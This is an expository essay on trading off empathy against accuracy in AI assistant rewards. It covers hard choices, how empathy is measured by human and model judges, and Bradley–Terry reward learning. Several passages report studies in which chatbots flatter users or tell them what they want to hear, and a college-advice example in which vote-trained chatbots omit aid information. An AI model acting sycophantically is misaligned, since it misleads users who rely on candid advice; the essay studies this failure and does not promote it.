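Suppose a man shows an assistant the eulogy he will read at his mother's funeral tomorrow and asks whether it is any good. The speech is loving but rambles. A gentle reply focuses on the best passages and suggests one cut. A candid reply warns him that the middle third will lose the mourners' attention and lists what to remove. Everything in both replies is true, and a careful judge who knows the man finds neither better than the other.

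The candid and gentle replies might be equally good. We can test this by rewording the gentle reply's one suggestion a little more clearly and leaving the rest alone, which makes the new gentle reply better than the old one. If the two original replies were equally good, the new one would also be better than the candid reply. But the judge still doesn't prefer it to the candid reply, so the original replies were not equally good, even though neither was better.

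Philosophers call such options incommensurable, and this way of detecting them is called the small-improvement test. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Kangyu Wang (2025) uses this test to define a hard choice. His main example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Being able to contribute slightly more to the war would not have settled the choice for him.

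On one view, known as epistemicism, one of the eulogy replies really is better, but by too little for the judge to notice. Similarly, a kitchen scale that reads to the nearest gram can show the same figure for two bags of flour with different weights, and will often still do so after someone adds a pinch to one of them. Wang acknowledges this view and reports that only a minority of philosophers hold it. He rejects it without arguing against it at length. He doubts it because Sartre's student could have had a perfect forecast of both futures and still found the choice hard.

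That seems right about the student. It is less convincing for an assistant's replies, because nobody can perfectly predict how a grieving man will take criticism, and without an agreed measure of empathy, the judge can give only very rough ratings. Some choices that look incommensurable in a rating exercise will just be difficult to rate.

Incommensurability is a relation between options, not between values. Even if empathy and honesty differ in kind, most choices between replies can still be easy. The frightened user who wants to stop her medicine overnight needs to hear that this is dangerous, and no amount of comfort makes up for leaving that out. The candid and gentle replies to the eulogy are hard to rank because each has a good deal of what matters. A single scale may therefore work for the medicine case but not for the eulogy.

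### Parity

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that options can compare in a fourth way besides "better", "worse" and "equal", which she calls parity. Two options are on a par when their values are in the same neighbourhood but have no precise exchange rate. Because the options are still comparable, Chang denies that tossing a coin is an acceptable way to choose between them on their merits. A coin toss would be acceptable if the options were equal, or if the only problem were a vague word that could be defined more precisely.

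Her chapter *Human in the Loop!* (2024) applies this to AI design. She argues that current systems do not allow for hard choices, which people face constantly, and that a machine meant to share human values should. When one arises, she says, the machine should stop and wait for a person to decide.

Wang agrees that the gap exists but doubts the remedy. He argues that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice back to the driver would be pointless and dangerous, and that people have for decades used ordinary software to make decisions without requiring it to recognise hard choices. He also thinks a coin toss is sometimes appropriate, for instance when choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona.

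The objection about speed is weaker for a chatbot. A car has a fraction of a second to decide, but an assistant can ask the man with the eulogy whether he wants encouragement or a critical edit, and let him choose. This won't always work, because a user in distress may be unable to answer, and asking what kind of honesty someone prefers can itself sound cold.

### Does the Pareto front already mark hard choices?

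In multi-objective methods, dominance leaves A and C unranked and keeps both on the Pareto front. Wang argues that this is not enough to represent hard choices, because agents designed as optimisers cannot tell incommensurable options from equal ones, or from options with a clear winner. He calls this the Identification Problem. A weighted sum never leaves a pair unranked, and two options can be on the same Pareto front for very different reasons.

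The support assistant example bears him out, though the engineer has a point, because dominance does pass the small-improvement test. If A's accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.41, the new version dominates the old one but is still unranked against C, as it should be in a hard choice. But even a large improvement can leave A and C unranked. Suppose A's accuracy rises to 0.89 and its empathy stays at 0.90. C has an empathy of 0.35 and an accuracy of 0.90, so its lead of 0.01 on accuracy keeps it on the front. Hardly anyone would find that choice hard, so treating every unranked pair on the front as a hard choice includes far too many pairs.

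Wang's suggested repair is to give the agent several reward models with slightly different weights. If all the models rank two options the same way, the agent has a preference; otherwise, it treats the choice as hard. This draws on a model by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one.

For example, four jurors might have empathy weights of 0.42, 0.46, 0.50 and 0.54. The first two prefer C to A and the other two prefer A, so the choice is hard. Raising A's accuracy to 0.41 changes no votes. If it is raised to 0.55, all four jurors prefer A and the choice becomes easy. The votes separate hard pairs from easy ones, which the front could not do.

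But all four jurors use weighted sums and rank B last, so a jury meant to respect conflicting values would unanimously reject the one balanced version. Jurors who used a distance rule would avoid that. Someone would also have to decide how much the jurors' weights may differ, which determines which choices count as hard. Wang offers the jury as a concept and has not tested it.

After the agent flags a hard choice, it must still resolve it, which for Wang means coming to prefer an option through deliberation, as Sartre's student might have done by deciding what sort of son or citizen to be. Picking at random or switching the jury off doesn't count. Wang's Resolution Problem is that no known AI agent can revise its own aims in this way. Some systems adjust their reward functions, but only under learning rules that people designed for their own purposes.

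It is not obvious that anyone should want to fix this. An assistant that resolved the eulogy case in Wang's sense would change how much weight it gave to candour, and that change could affect its answer to the next user's medical question. Wang is undecided. He sees a possible gain if society ever holds AI agents accountable for their choices, but also a risk that their objectives will drift and become harder to inspect.

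A language model will readily describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang regards this as acting out the role of a decision-maker, since the model predicts text and does not weigh the options as its own. Whether or not Wang is right, developers typically make the trade-off during training, when they combine the goals into one score, so a model that discusses a dilemma thoughtfully may already have a settled tendency to be gentle.

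### What choices reveal

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute the idea that training on human judgements avoids the problem because people presumably make these trade-offs sensibly. They describe a "preferentist" outlook behind most alignment work, in which people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, rational agents maximise expected utility, and an aligned system should satisfy one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many. Reward models like those Ouyang and colleagues trained assume that a single utility lies behind people's choices.

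Part of their criticism is that people's preferences can be incomplete. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom may have no preference, yet be far from indifferent. They cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people. Preferences also leave out the reasons for a choice. If someone chose the candid reply, their preference doesn't show whether candour, brevity or tone decided it, so it is a poor guide to what they would want in a new situation.

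Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in three stages. People evaluate options under separate concepts such as helpfulness, then put those evaluations on a common scale as far as they can, and then decide, possibly with some pairs of options still unranked. The researchers would align AI systems with norms that suit the system's role and that the people affected have agreed on, rather than with preferences. For a general chatbot, that means the standards of a good assistant.

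Wang objects that such norms produce hard choices of their own. Saying that a good assistant is both kind and candid doesn't settle the eulogy case. The norms would still help in other cases, for example by ruling out version A's tendency to leave a dangerous belief uncorrected.

The best reply from defenders of a single scale is that an assistant has to write something. Over thousands of conversations, it will give up some accuracy for some empathy, or decline to, and an observer can work out the rate from those choices. Economists have applied this reasoning, called revealed preference, to shoppers since the 1930s. The stakes are higher in liver allocation, where one policy that researchers simulated ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Whoever sets that penalty sets an exchange rate between urgency and distance, even if they believe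 such values can't be put on one scale, and refusing to state the rate would only hide it.

This point is hard to rebut for deployed systems, and it is a good reason to publish the rates, but it is weaker as a point about values. Suppose the developers choose B. Choosing it over A implies that 0.20 of accuracy is worth at least 0.30 of empathy. Choosing it over C implies that 0.25 of empathy is worth at least 0.30 of accuracy. No fixed rate satisfies both. The defender can let the rate vary with the scores, but a single utility function then fits only if the developers' choices are complete and transitive, which the small-improvement argument puts in doubt.

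Defenders of a single scale can also warn that people with gaps in their preferences are open to exploitation. The judge of the eulogy replies might swap the clearer gentle reply for the candid one, then swap that for the original gentle one, and end up with a worse reply than at the start. The judge can prevent this by remembering which replies were given up and never accepting one that is worse than any of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that an agent can be rational without maximising any utility function.

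Choices are ambiguous evidence of what people value. Wang lists three possible reasons he chose Lisbon over Barcelona: he prefers it, he picked it arbitrarily, or he found the choice hard and then talked himself into a preference. The recorded choice is the same in each case, so fitting a reward function to many such records would count arbitrary picks as information about value.

The fitted reward must then give every reply a number, so it cannot leave a pair unranked. Suppose it scores the candid reply and the original gentle reply at 0.70 each, and the slightly clearer gentle reply at 0.71. In a GRPO group of these three, only the clearer gentle reply is above average, so training makes it more likely and the other two less likely. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the gap of 0.01 has the same effect on the update as a gap of 0.30. The judge's decisions would therefore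 help to train a gentler model, even though the judge saw no reason to prefer gentleness to candour.

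## What is empathy, and how well can it be measured?

Developers can weight an empathy score, set a minimum for it or rank replies by it, but someone has to produce the score first. That is hard because "empathy" can mean several different things, and a good measure of one can be a poor measure of the others.

### Three kinds of empathy

Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person thinks and feels. Affective empathy is sharing some of those feelings. Compassionate concern is wanting things to go better for the person. Someone listening to the frightened user might work out that she now fears the pills more than the illness, feel some of that fear, and want her to come through safely.

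People can recognize someone's feelings, share them, or feel concern for that person, and they can do one without the others. A fraudster may read fear accurately and exploit it. A nurse who absorbs every patient's distress may be too upset to help. For this reason, a questionnaire that the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues published in 1987 scores concern for someone else separately from the respondent's own distress.

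Developers can also ask a chatbot for each kind of empathy separately. In their first study for *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) used conversations with chatbots instructed to take the user's viewpoint, resonate with the user's feelings, or express concern for the user's well-being. All three instructions concern what the chatbot writes, not whether anything in the system corresponds to sharing a feeling.

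### Felt, expressed and perceived empathy

Felt empathy is what a doctor feels for a patient, expressed empathy is what the doctor's words convey, and perceived empathy is the patient's impression of those words. The three can differ, since a doctor who feels nothing may say exactly the right thing, and the patient may still not hear it as kind. The patient may hear kindness instead in a clumsy remark from a doctor who feels deeply for them.

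A score computed from text can measure expressed empathy, because that is contained in the words. It can only predict perceived empathy, which also depends on the reader. It can't measure felt empathy in a chatbot, at least by the strict test that Lin (2027) applies to psychological measures in *From Prompts to Constructs*. That test requires that the attribute exist in whatever is being measured and that changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. A language model can write that it worries about the future, but human anxiety presupposes a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that current models have anything like these.

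A reward for empathetic replies doesn't depend on settling this. Lin distinguishes studying a language model's psychology from using a model as a tool to score text. A scoring tool mainly has to be accurate and give the same answer when someone rewords its instructions. Researchers who study empathetic text often also limit themselves to what the text shows. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) accepted only qualities that a reader could observe in a written transcript, which leaves out a therapist's tone of voice and facial expression.

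### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, and an empathy score can be consistent in some ways but not others. Test–retest reliability means that the same judge gives the same reply the same score on another day. Parallel-forms reliability means that two differently worded versions of the instructions lead to the same score. Internal consistency means that questions meant to capture the same quality get similar answers. Inter-rater reliability means that different judges agree.

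Language models can fail these tests in ways people seldom do. Lin describes an experiment in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's moral preferences. In another study, models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. A team that uses a language model to score empathy therefore has to check whether changing the punctuation affects the scores.

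A reliable measure of empathy can still be a bad one. Suppose a developer scores empathy by counting how often a reply contains the word "sorry". The count is perfectly reliable, because any two people will get the same number, but it lacks construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after.

Several kinds of evidence can support construct validity. Convergent evidence shows that the score rises and falls with other measures of the same concept. An empathy score, for example, should rise and fall with the ratings of people who received the replies. Discriminant evidence shows that the score doesn't simply track something else, such as the reply's length or how much it agrees with the user. The "sorry" count would probably do badly on both, since a long apology for a late parcel would score higher than a perceptive question about a bereavement.

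### Measures that don't match their definitions

A researcher can define empathy carefully and then collect labels that leave out most of that definition. In *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) examined 18 tasks from nine English-language datasets, in which a model predicts a label related to empathy from a piece of text. Two of the researchers rated every task from 1 to 5 on how detailed its definition of empathy was and how directly its labels matched that definition. They also rated how likely the situation was to bring out empathy.

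In one dataset of condolences from the online forum Reddit, the labels don't fully capture the definition of empathy behind them. The definition draws on a theory with six dimensions along which an observer can appraise someone else's situation, but annotators considered all six at once and gave a single empathy rating. The dataset scores high for its definition but low for how well the labels match it, because no one can tell from a single rating which dimensions a writer had understood.

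Lahnala and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups. Direct tasks label specific parts of the definition, such as particular counselling behaviours. Abstract tasks reduce the definition to a broader label, as the condolence rating does. Adjacent tasks predict related things, such as the intensity of an emotion.

They then tested whether these differences matter. They trained a small language model on one task, trained it further on a second, and compared it with a model trained only on the second. If all 18 tasks captured the same quality, training on one should usually improve performance on another. Across the 306 pairings, significant improvements were rare and significant harm was much more common. Performance on abstract tasks never improved significantly. How detailed the definitions were and how well the labels matched them predicted the results better than dataset size or text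 similarity.

This suggests that measures of empathy across the field don't agree well with each other. But the tasks also differ in format and source, which could prevent transfer even between two good measures, and the ratings reflect the judgement of two people. Still, a developer who downloads an "empathy classifier" can't assume it measures the same thing as another one.

### Experts, crowdworkers and language models as judges

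The most detailed comparison of judges of empathy so far is *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025). Three experts, a varying number of crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) and three language models answered the same questions about 200 text conversations in which one speaker shares a personal problem and the other offers support.

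The questions came from four frameworks. Empathetic Dialogues has one question each about empathy, relevance and fluency. EPITOME has questions about how strongly a reply expresses warmth or concern, explores the other person's feelings, and communicates an understanding of them. Perceived Empathy has nine, including some about how far a reply would make the person feel understood, validated or cared for. Lend an Ear has six, some about good listening and some about faults such as dismissing emotions.

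Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement here is the average squared gap between two judges' ratings, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. For example, if randomly pairing the ratings would give an average squared gap of 2.0 and the actual average is 0.8, kappa is 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

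Across all 21 questions, the experts' median agreement with one another was 0.58. The language model used for the main analysis, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a median agreement of 0.60 with the experts. The crowdworkers had a median of 0.33. (Kumar and colleagues write 0.20 in their discussion, but 0.33 is the figure in their results and the one that fits their question-by-question values.) These medians cover a wide range:

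| What the judges rated | Experts with each other | Language model with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explores the person's feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Expresses warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Communicates understanding of feelings | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

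Experts agreed most on concrete features of a reply, such as whether it asked a question or gave advice. They agreed much less on whether a reply communicates understanding, which is close to the centre of what most people mean by empathy. The crowd agreed most with the experts on warmth, the only question where that agreement passed 0.58.

The language model's slight lead over the experts is less impressive than it looks. Kumar and colleagues compared each expert with another single expert but compared the language model with the median of all three, which is less noisy than any one person's ratings. The crowd was also compared with the median and still did worse. The language model also did badly at spotting dismissive replies, which anyone training a supportive chatbot would particularly want to catch.

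Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, a supporter answers a troubled person with "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats the person's own trouble as something that happens to everyone. One crowdworker agreed, but three others marked the same line as validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, and demonstrating understanding. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers credit good intentions. An hour of training hadn't brought the EPITOME crowdworkers up to the experts' level, and averaging several crowdworkers' ratings didn't close the gap either.

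For eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, experts' answers to the other questions predicted over 90% of the variation in their ratings. The experts seem to have based all nine ratings on one overall impression, even though a reply could make someone feel cared for without making them feel understood. A developer who used the nine scores as separate objectives would mostly be counting that impression repeatedly.

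Some of the people who had received the support also rated it. On six of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, the crowd's ratings matched the recipients' better than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that recipients and crowdworkers may both have inflated their ratings out of politeness, which could explain some of the match. Even so, experts who apply a theory of good listening are judging expressed empathy, and an agreement of 0.11 suggests that they are poor at predicting the empathy people perceive.

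### Consistent judges can still be wrong

Language models are cheap to run, so a developer can pool several to get steadier scores. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the company Cylingo used judges from five model families to score emotional support. Agreement was 0.47 to 0.63 for individual judges and about 0.84 for the pooled panel. The researchers put agreement between human raters on such material at about 0.45.

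Pooling alone can produce a rise of that size. If judges have an average correlation of r with each other, the reliability of the average of n judges is

n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With five judges and an r of 0.51, this comes to 0.84. Averaging cancels the judges' independent errors but keeps the errors they share. If all five score the same stock phrases too highly, the average will also be too high. On a set of conversations between people, the judges' scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.40. A statistic that handles tied ratings better gave 0.15, which Huang and colleagues attribute to human ratings bunching at the top of the scale.

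Scoring a conversation again with the same judge helps even less. When the same judge scored a conversation twice, the scatter was 0.095 on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.439 between judges from different families. A developer who tested only one judge would see almost identical scores each time and could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy.

Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that such scores can measure something real. They had a language model rate therapists' turns in transcripts of about 2,000 hours of therapy. On a validation sample, its empathy scores agreed fairly well with those of trained students, with intraclass correlations of 0.60 to 0.75 (another measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect). Overall agreement differed little among the six models they tried, which ranged from the old GPT-4o-mini to Claude Opus 4.8. After turns with higher empathy scores, clients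 disclosed slightly more about themselves, as theories of therapy predict.

Clients also expressed more sadness, anxiety and fear after those turns, and slightly less enjoyment. These are small associations in observational data, so they don't show that empathy caused the change. But they suggest a problem with measuring empathy by how cheerful the other person becomes. A good therapist may help someone voice a grief they had been avoiding, which would lower a mood score taken at that moment.

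### Ratings and rankings

People use rating scales differently. One person might give a 5 to any polite reply, while another saves it for exceptional ones. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) reports large differences between people in both the average and the spread of their empathy ratings, but it also reports that people tend to agree on which of two replies to the same question is more empathetic.

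They used this to test automatic evaluators. Some questions were everyday ones with no single right answer, and others were verifiable ones with a reference answer. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic reply and a non-empathetic one with similar factual content, and a smaller model wrote a short neutral reply. Three to five people rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the median. They then paired the empathetic reply with each of the other two and checked how often an evaluator ranked the reply with the higher human median first.

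| Evaluator | Everyday questions | Verifiable questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Best evaluator trained by Shi and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Older warmth score | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

The older warmth score put the right reply first at a rate of 0.31, worse than a coin toss, which would do so about half the time. It uses the small language model GPT-2 to compare how likely a text is in warm and in less warm language. When Shi and colleagues tried it on a few handwritten replies, "OK." scored 0.153, higher than all three caring replies. The longest caring reply, which contained sympathy, an apology and an offer to listen, scored lowest of all at 0.091. The researchers suspect that length affects the score more than empathetic phrasing does. Like the "sorry" count, the score is highly reliable, since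 it always gives the same text the same number, but it has poor construct validity as a measure of empathy.

The figures for Gemini and GPT-4o are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. GPT-4o wrote the replies with instructions to be empathetic or not, so many pairs differed plainly. Shi and colleagues found that both models were less reliable when the difference was subtle. GPT-4o had also written the replies it was judging, which may have made them easier for it to judge. Agreement with a median hides disagreement among the human raters.

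The evaluators agreed less on absolute scores. The same untuned Llama model received 0.500 from GPT-4o and 0.987 from one of the new evaluators, which could also give scores above 1. Shi and colleagues advise against comparing numbers from different evaluators. Evaluators could even disagree about whether a model's score had risen or fallen. After the researchers trained a Qwen model to adapt its tone to the topic, one evaluator scored it higher than before and five scored it lower.

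### Empathy and flattery

An empathy score should distinguish an understanding reply from a flattering one. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or good advice. Rehani and colleagues built a questionnaire to measure it in conversations that have no right answer. In three studies, 877 people each read one conversation between a chatbot and a user. The final questionnaire has eight statements in three groups: uncritical agreement ("Supported A's viewpoint"), obsequiousness ("Showed excessive flattery") and excitement about the conversation.

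In the second and third studies, participants also completed a separate 12-item questionnaire on the chatbot's empathy. Chatbots that seemed more sycophantic also seemed more empathetic, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.24. The three groups of statements behaved differently:

| Part of the scale | Correlation with empathy, second study | Correlation with empathy, third study |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 0.34 | 0.34 |
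| Obsequiousness | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| Excitement | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Although readers didn't mistake open flattery for empathy, they tended to see more empathy in a chatbot that backed the user and never questioned the user's assumptions. This is a partial failure of discriminant validity, because someone can understand a friend's anger and still say the friend was wrong. The overlap is modest, since a correlation of 0.32 means the two scores share about 10% of their variation. Noise in the ratings probably hides some of the true overlap.

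Another possible explanation is that readers noticed a real difference in the replies. The researchers took their conversations from chatbots instructed either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user, and the agreeable ones may really have shown more understanding. Separating the two explanations would require chatbots that disagree warmly and chatbots that agree coldly. The problem for a reward is similar either way. If agreement and empathy usually appear together in the text that people rate, a model trained on the ratings can raise its score by agreeing.

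Language models may separate these qualities less well than people do. Rehani and colleagues had three models apply the questionnaire to 838 conversations. All three clearly distinguished the flattering chatbots from the challenging ones, which the researchers count as a success. But people in the second study had rated the flattering and challenging chatbots almost equally excited about the conversation, at 3.93 and 3.51 out of 5, whereas GPT-4 gave them 4.92 and 2.76. The models seem to have classified a chatbot as sycophantic and then raised its scores on every quality.

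### What the reader brings

People can perceive different levels of empathy in the same text. Rehani and colleagues cite experiments by Rubin and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, in which labelling AI-written replies as written by a human or by an AI significantly changed how people perceived the replies and what they felt on reading them. A score computed from the words alone can't reflect this effect. Ratings may also not match users' perceptions if the raters don't know who wrote the replies but the users know they are talking to a chatbot.

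Whether the reader took part in the conversation may also matter. Participants in Rehani and colleagues' studies read other people's conversations, and the researchers point out that someone receiving the flattery may simply feel understood by the chatbot.

There is less direct evidence on cultural differences, though researchers expect them to matter. Lahnala and colleagues studied only English text, but they expect people to express and perceive empathy differently across languages, and across situations and relationships among English speakers. Shi and colleagues caution that their evaluators, trained mainly on English and counselling-style material, may not work in other languages or settings. Huang and colleagues cite research showing that disagreement about conversational quality is related to raters' identity and culture. If so, adding more raters will give a more precise estimate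 of what the largest group likes, without averaging out the disagreement.

### Choosing what to reward

Rankings are a safer basis for a reward than absolute scores because raters can agree on which version is better but differ in how strictly they score. Suppose a lenient rater would give version A of the support assistant a 5 for empathy and version C a 4, and a strict rater would give them a 3 and a 2. If the lenient rater sees only C and the strict rater sees only A, C gets a 4 and A gets a 3, even though both raters would rank A higher. Asking each rater to compare the two versions avoids this error.

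GRPO gets part of this benefit from ordinary scores. If one judge scores every reply in a group, GRPO's rescaling within the group cancels out how lenient the judge is and how widely it spreads its scores. It doesn't remove any preference the judge has for agreement or stock phrases. One model's replies to the same prompt may also differ only slightly, and Shi and colleagues found language-model judges less reliable when differences are small.

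Rankings are also enough for some methods of handling several goals. Dominance depends only on order, so the developers can find the Pareto front (A, B and C) knowing only that the versions rank A, B, C, D on empathy. They can also use a floor on accuracy, because they then need to know only which passing version is the most empathetic. Weighted sums and the Chebyshev rule require information that a ranking doesn't provide, namely how much more empathetic one version is than another.

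Every ranking depends on the choice of judge, because different judges define empathy differently. Crowdworkers would reward the remark that everyone wishes things were different, and experts would penalise it. Frameworks also differ on advice. Perceived Empathy counts practical advice as support, but Lend an Ear treats unsolicited advice as a fault. Huang and colleagues also give credit for holding back advice. They found that the score for holding back fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, while the average across all nine qualities they measured fell by only 0.32.

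The frightened user doesn't ask for advice about her medicine. Urging her to keep taking it until she has spoken to a doctor could raise a reply's score under Perceived Empathy and lower it under Lend an Ear. The choice of framework therefore helps determine whether the empathy reward supports the accuracy reward or conflicts with it.

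## How can rewards and trade-offs be learned from people's judgements?

A ranking shows which of two replies is more empathetic but not by how much. If many people compare the same two replies, the share who agree can be used to estimate the size of the difference. Most reward models for language models get their scores this way, so a large gap between two scores shows that people tend to agree on which reply is better, but not necessarily that it is much better.

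### From votes to rewards

The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every reply a positive strength and assumes that a reply's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths. A reply with a strength of 3 therefore beats one with a strength of 1 three times out of four. If each strength is written as e^r, where r is the reward, the chance that someone prefers reply a to reply b is

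P = e^r(a) ÷ (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

The last expression is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Solving for that difference gives

r(a) − r(b) = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

If people are evenly split, the gap is 0. If 75% prefer a, the gap is ln 3 (about 1.10), and if 95% do, it is ln 19 (about 2.94).

For each comparison, training penalises the reward model by −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the reply the person chose. With a gap of 1.10, the penalty is 0.29 if the person picks the higher-scoring reply and 1.39 if they pick the other. If 75 people in 100 pick the higher-scoring reply, the average penalty is lowest when the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10.

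The gap measures how much people agree, not how much better a reply is. Suppose 95% of judges prefer the reworded gentle reply to the man with the eulogy because it is slightly clearer than the original. The model learns a gap of 2.94 for a trivial improvement. If 75% of judges prefer a reply that would help him far more, the model learns a gap of only 1.10.

### Two scores with no exchange rate

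Adding 5 to every reward leaves every gap unchanged, so comparisons don't fix the zero point that multiplying the scores would need.

Comparisons also don't give different qualities a common unit. Suppose 95% of raters find version A of the support assistant more empathetic than version C, and 99% find C more accurate. Two separately trained reward models would put A ahead by 2.94 on empathy and C ahead by 4.60 on accuracy. Adding the rewards puts C ahead by 1.65, but only because raters agree more about accuracy, even though nobody has said that accuracy matters more than empathy.

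To find an exchange rate, someone has to ask people which version they prefer overall. If w_e and w_a are the weights on the two rewards, the chance that a person prefers A is the logistic function of

2.94 × w_e − 4.60 × w_a

If people split evenly, this expression must be 0, so a unit of the empathy reward counts 1.56 times as much as a unit of the accuracy reward. One evenly split pair gives only the ratio of the weights. Other pairs are needed to find the size of the weights and to check whether the same ratio fits every pair.

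*REMOR* (2025) used this approach to set the weights for a model that writes peer reviews of scientific papers. The standard Bradley–Terry fit gave some qualities of a review a negative weight, as if people wanted less of them. The researchers considered this senseless and required every weight to be positive, so the final weights reflect their judgement as well as the choices people made. Negative weights can appear when two qualities usually rise together, because it is then hard to tell from the data which one people were responding to. Warmth and agreement could easily cause the same problem.

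### One model for several qualities

Early systems often used a separate reward model for each quality. In their 2024 overview, Vamplew and colleagues describe one that combined rewards for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness in a weighted sum. They also describe a 2024 system by Haoxiang Wang and colleagues that traded off 19 objectives, including honesty, verbosity and safety, using weights that depended on the context.

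A reward model of this second type has several outputs and a gate, a small network that reads the prompt and gives each output a weight. For a question about medicine, the gate might put 0.9 on accuracy and 0.1 on empathy, and C wins with a total of 0.845. For a message about a bereavement, it might put 0.6 on empathy, and A wins with 0.70. Developers can train the gate on overall comparisons, so the people who made those comparisons set the trade-off without stating it. The total for any one prompt is still a weighted sum, so no weights from the gate can make B win.

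Reward models with several outputs need people to score each quality, and such scores are scarcer than choices between two replies. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to get more out of the existing scores by training one network to produce both a single Bradley–Terry reward, learned from a large set of comparisons, and predicted ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. They trained the network on the sum of the two errors, so both kinds of data shape its internal representation of a reply.

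The researchers tested whether a policy could exploit the reward when its prompts came from a different source than the reward model's training data. In one test, a small language model wrote up to 405 replies to each prompt and the reward model picked the best. A larger reward model, standing in for human judges, then scored the winners. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models worked less well than using a plain Bradley–Terry model, because the model of the separate qualities was weaker and made the averaged score worse. The joint network beat all the alternatives, and did about as well when the researchers used only its single reward and ignored its ratings for separate qualities.

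To explain this, Zhang and colleagues proved that a high single reward guarantees a minimum average score across the separate qualities. The proof assumes that ratings tend to rise with overall preference, and it guarantees no minimum for any individual quality. Version A has the highest average of the three versions, 0.65, despite an accuracy of 0.40, so the guarantee is of little use when empathy and accuracy conflict.

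A reward model can also leave the trade-off open until it is used. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes one that is given a few example judgements before it scores anything, so whoever chooses the examples sets the trade-off. The researchers varied the share of examples that favoured answering a request over refusing it, from none to all. As the share rose, the model got better at recognising when to answer and worse at recognising when to refuse.

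### When people disagree

So far, the votes have come from people who might all want the same thing, with their votes differing only by chance. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what happens when people want different things. They call anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context", such as who is judging or which instructions they were given.

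Votes record which reply people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it, so a model fitted to votes can favour the reply with the lower average utility. Suppose 60% of users mildly prefer a validating reply, with a utility of 1 against 0 for a candid one. The other 40% strongly prefer the candid reply, with a utility of 10 against 0 for the validating one. The validating reply gets 60% of the votes, so a Bradley–Terry model puts it ahead by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, even though its average utility is 0.6 and the candid reply's is 4.0.

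Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine the same thing happening to a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is American aid for students from low-income families. Training on users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

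With more than two replies, the result also depends on which other replies people compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and every pair equally likely to come up, Bradley–Terry learning ranks options by their Borda count, the average chance of being preferred to another option. Suppose the developers add a brusque reply. The 60% rank validating first, candid second and brusque last, and the 40% rank candid first, brusque second and validating last.

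| Reply | Against validating | Against candid | Against brusque | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Candid | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Brusque | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The candid reply now has the highest reward, although the votes between it and the validating reply haven't changed. Developers who choose which replies to show people can therefore change the winner without meaning to.

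Raters can also change which reply wins by lying about their preferences. If the 60% claim to like the brusque reply better than the candid one, the candid reply's average falls to 40% and the validating reply wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this incentive to misreport is a general feature of learning from pooled votes.

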